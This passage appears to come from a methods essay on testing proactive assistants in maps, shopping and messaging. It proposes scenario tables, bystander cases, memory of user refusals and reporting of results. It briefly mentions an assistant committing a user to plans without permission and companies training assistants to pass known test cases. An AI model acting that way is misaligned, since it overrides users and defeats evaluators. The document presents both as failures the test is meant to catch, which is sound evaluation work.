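**Disagreement between people.** *KnowU-Bench* partly accounts for differences between users by placing four of them in the same situation, where the right decision depends on each person's routine. In a group chat, however, one message reaches everybody. If three people welcome it and one doesn't, a test should report both figures instead of treating the majority view as correct. For 23% of the messages in PITCH, no moment was acceptable to everyone.

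### What companies can learn from product experiments

In a product experiment, often called an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of an app and compares the results. Amazon could run one to find out whether its assistant causes people to spend more, since its figure of 50% more spending per order doesn't establish the cause.

Experiments of this kind can measure things that benchmarks with recorded chats can't: how often people want help, whether they get used to suggestions or tire of them, and how many turn the assistant off. They also show what follows an intervention, such as a missed turning or a cancelled order. But they need to run for months, because people may try a new feature out of curiosity in the first week and hate it by the third month.

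Product records are much worse at revealing missed opportunities. If the assistant stays silent and the driver spends 15 minutes looking for parking, the log may show only a longer journey. The records show even less about how bystanders are affected. Talukder and Haque point out that a false alarm interrupts everyone in a conversation, including people who never agreed to have an assistant there, but a company usually hears only from its own user.

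Benchmarks can test such cases deliberately, including ones too dangerous to try on real customers. They can also compare competing assistants in the same situations before release. Outsiders with access to the assistant can run benchmarks, whereas a product experiment normally requires the company's cooperation, and the company chooses which results to publish.

### A proposed test for maps, shopping and messaging

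The test proposed here combines methods from the studies above and would need a trial before anyone relied on its scores. It would run the complete assistant, including the host company's instructions and tools.

Each situation would come in three versions that differ in one or two facts, so that silence, asking and acting are each right once.

| Situation | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
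| **Maps:** a driver is ten minutes from a theatre | The theatre ticket includes a parking space | The driver has no space, and nearby car parks are filling up | The driver asked earlier for any space under £10, and one costs £8 |
| **Shopping:** a customer is running out of dishwasher tablets | A new pack arrives tomorrow | The usual pack has sold out, and another brand costs the same | The customer has a standing order for packs under €15, and the usual one costs €12 |
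| **Messaging:** a sister asks "Can you have Mum on Saturday?" | The user is already typing a reply | The user hasn't replied by Friday evening | The user is driving and has already approved an automatic reply saying so |

In the messaging example, asking means offering to help with a draft, and acting means sending only the approved automatic reply. An assistant that agreed to Saturday on the user's behalf would fail every version of the example.

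*Persistent Memory for Real-World Egocentric Streaming Video Assistants* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) already uses a similar method. Many of its cases include moments when the assistant should speak and moments when it should stay silent, and the score weights both equally. An assistant that always speaks, or never does, can get at most half the points on such a case. The proposed test could be stricter and count a situation as passed only if the assistant handles all three versions correctly. An assistant that got each version right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would then pass only 51% of situations.

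As in PITCH, people who use these apps would judge the cases, preferably ones from their own journeys, purchases and chats, and could mark several moments or responses as acceptable. Sales experts and language models could suggest cases but wouldn't decide the right answers.

#### Cases with a bystander

Some situations would appear twice, once with the user alone and once with someone else present. For example, the suggestion about hospital parking could be tested first with Tom alone in the car and then with Elena beside him. A shopping assistant could announce a price drop on a birthday present while the recipient is using the shared tablet. In a family chat, an assistant could offer the user a summary privately or post it for everyone.

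The bystanders would give their own judgments, and the test would report these separately from the user's. Privacy benchmarks provide ways to check what the assistant revealed. Some cases would contain no clue that anyone else is there, and the assistant would pass these if it kept sensitive details out of spoken suggestions by default.

#### Remembering a refusal

*KnowU-Bench* checks whether an agent stops after the user says no, and Huang and colleagues test reminders that carry over between sessions. The proposed test would combine the two. If a driver answers "not now" to a parking suggestion, the assistant should drop it for that journey but may try again another day. If the driver says "don't suggest parking again", the assistant should still not suggest it a week later, even in different words. It should still help if the driver asks where to park.

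The test would repeat these checks with a few stored memories and then with about 2,000, because Chen and Wang found that false alarms become much more common as memory grows.

#### Reporting the results

Testers would report separate rates for silence, asking and acting, and how often the assistant respected refusals. They would then estimate how often people want help from records of ordinary app use, and use that estimate to convert the rates into false interruptions per hour. If the test used simulated users, they would report results from at least two different models and check a sample with real people.

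Some of the test cases would have to stay secret and change regularly. Otherwise a company could train its assistant to stay quiet about theatre parking but still interrupt drivers in other situations.
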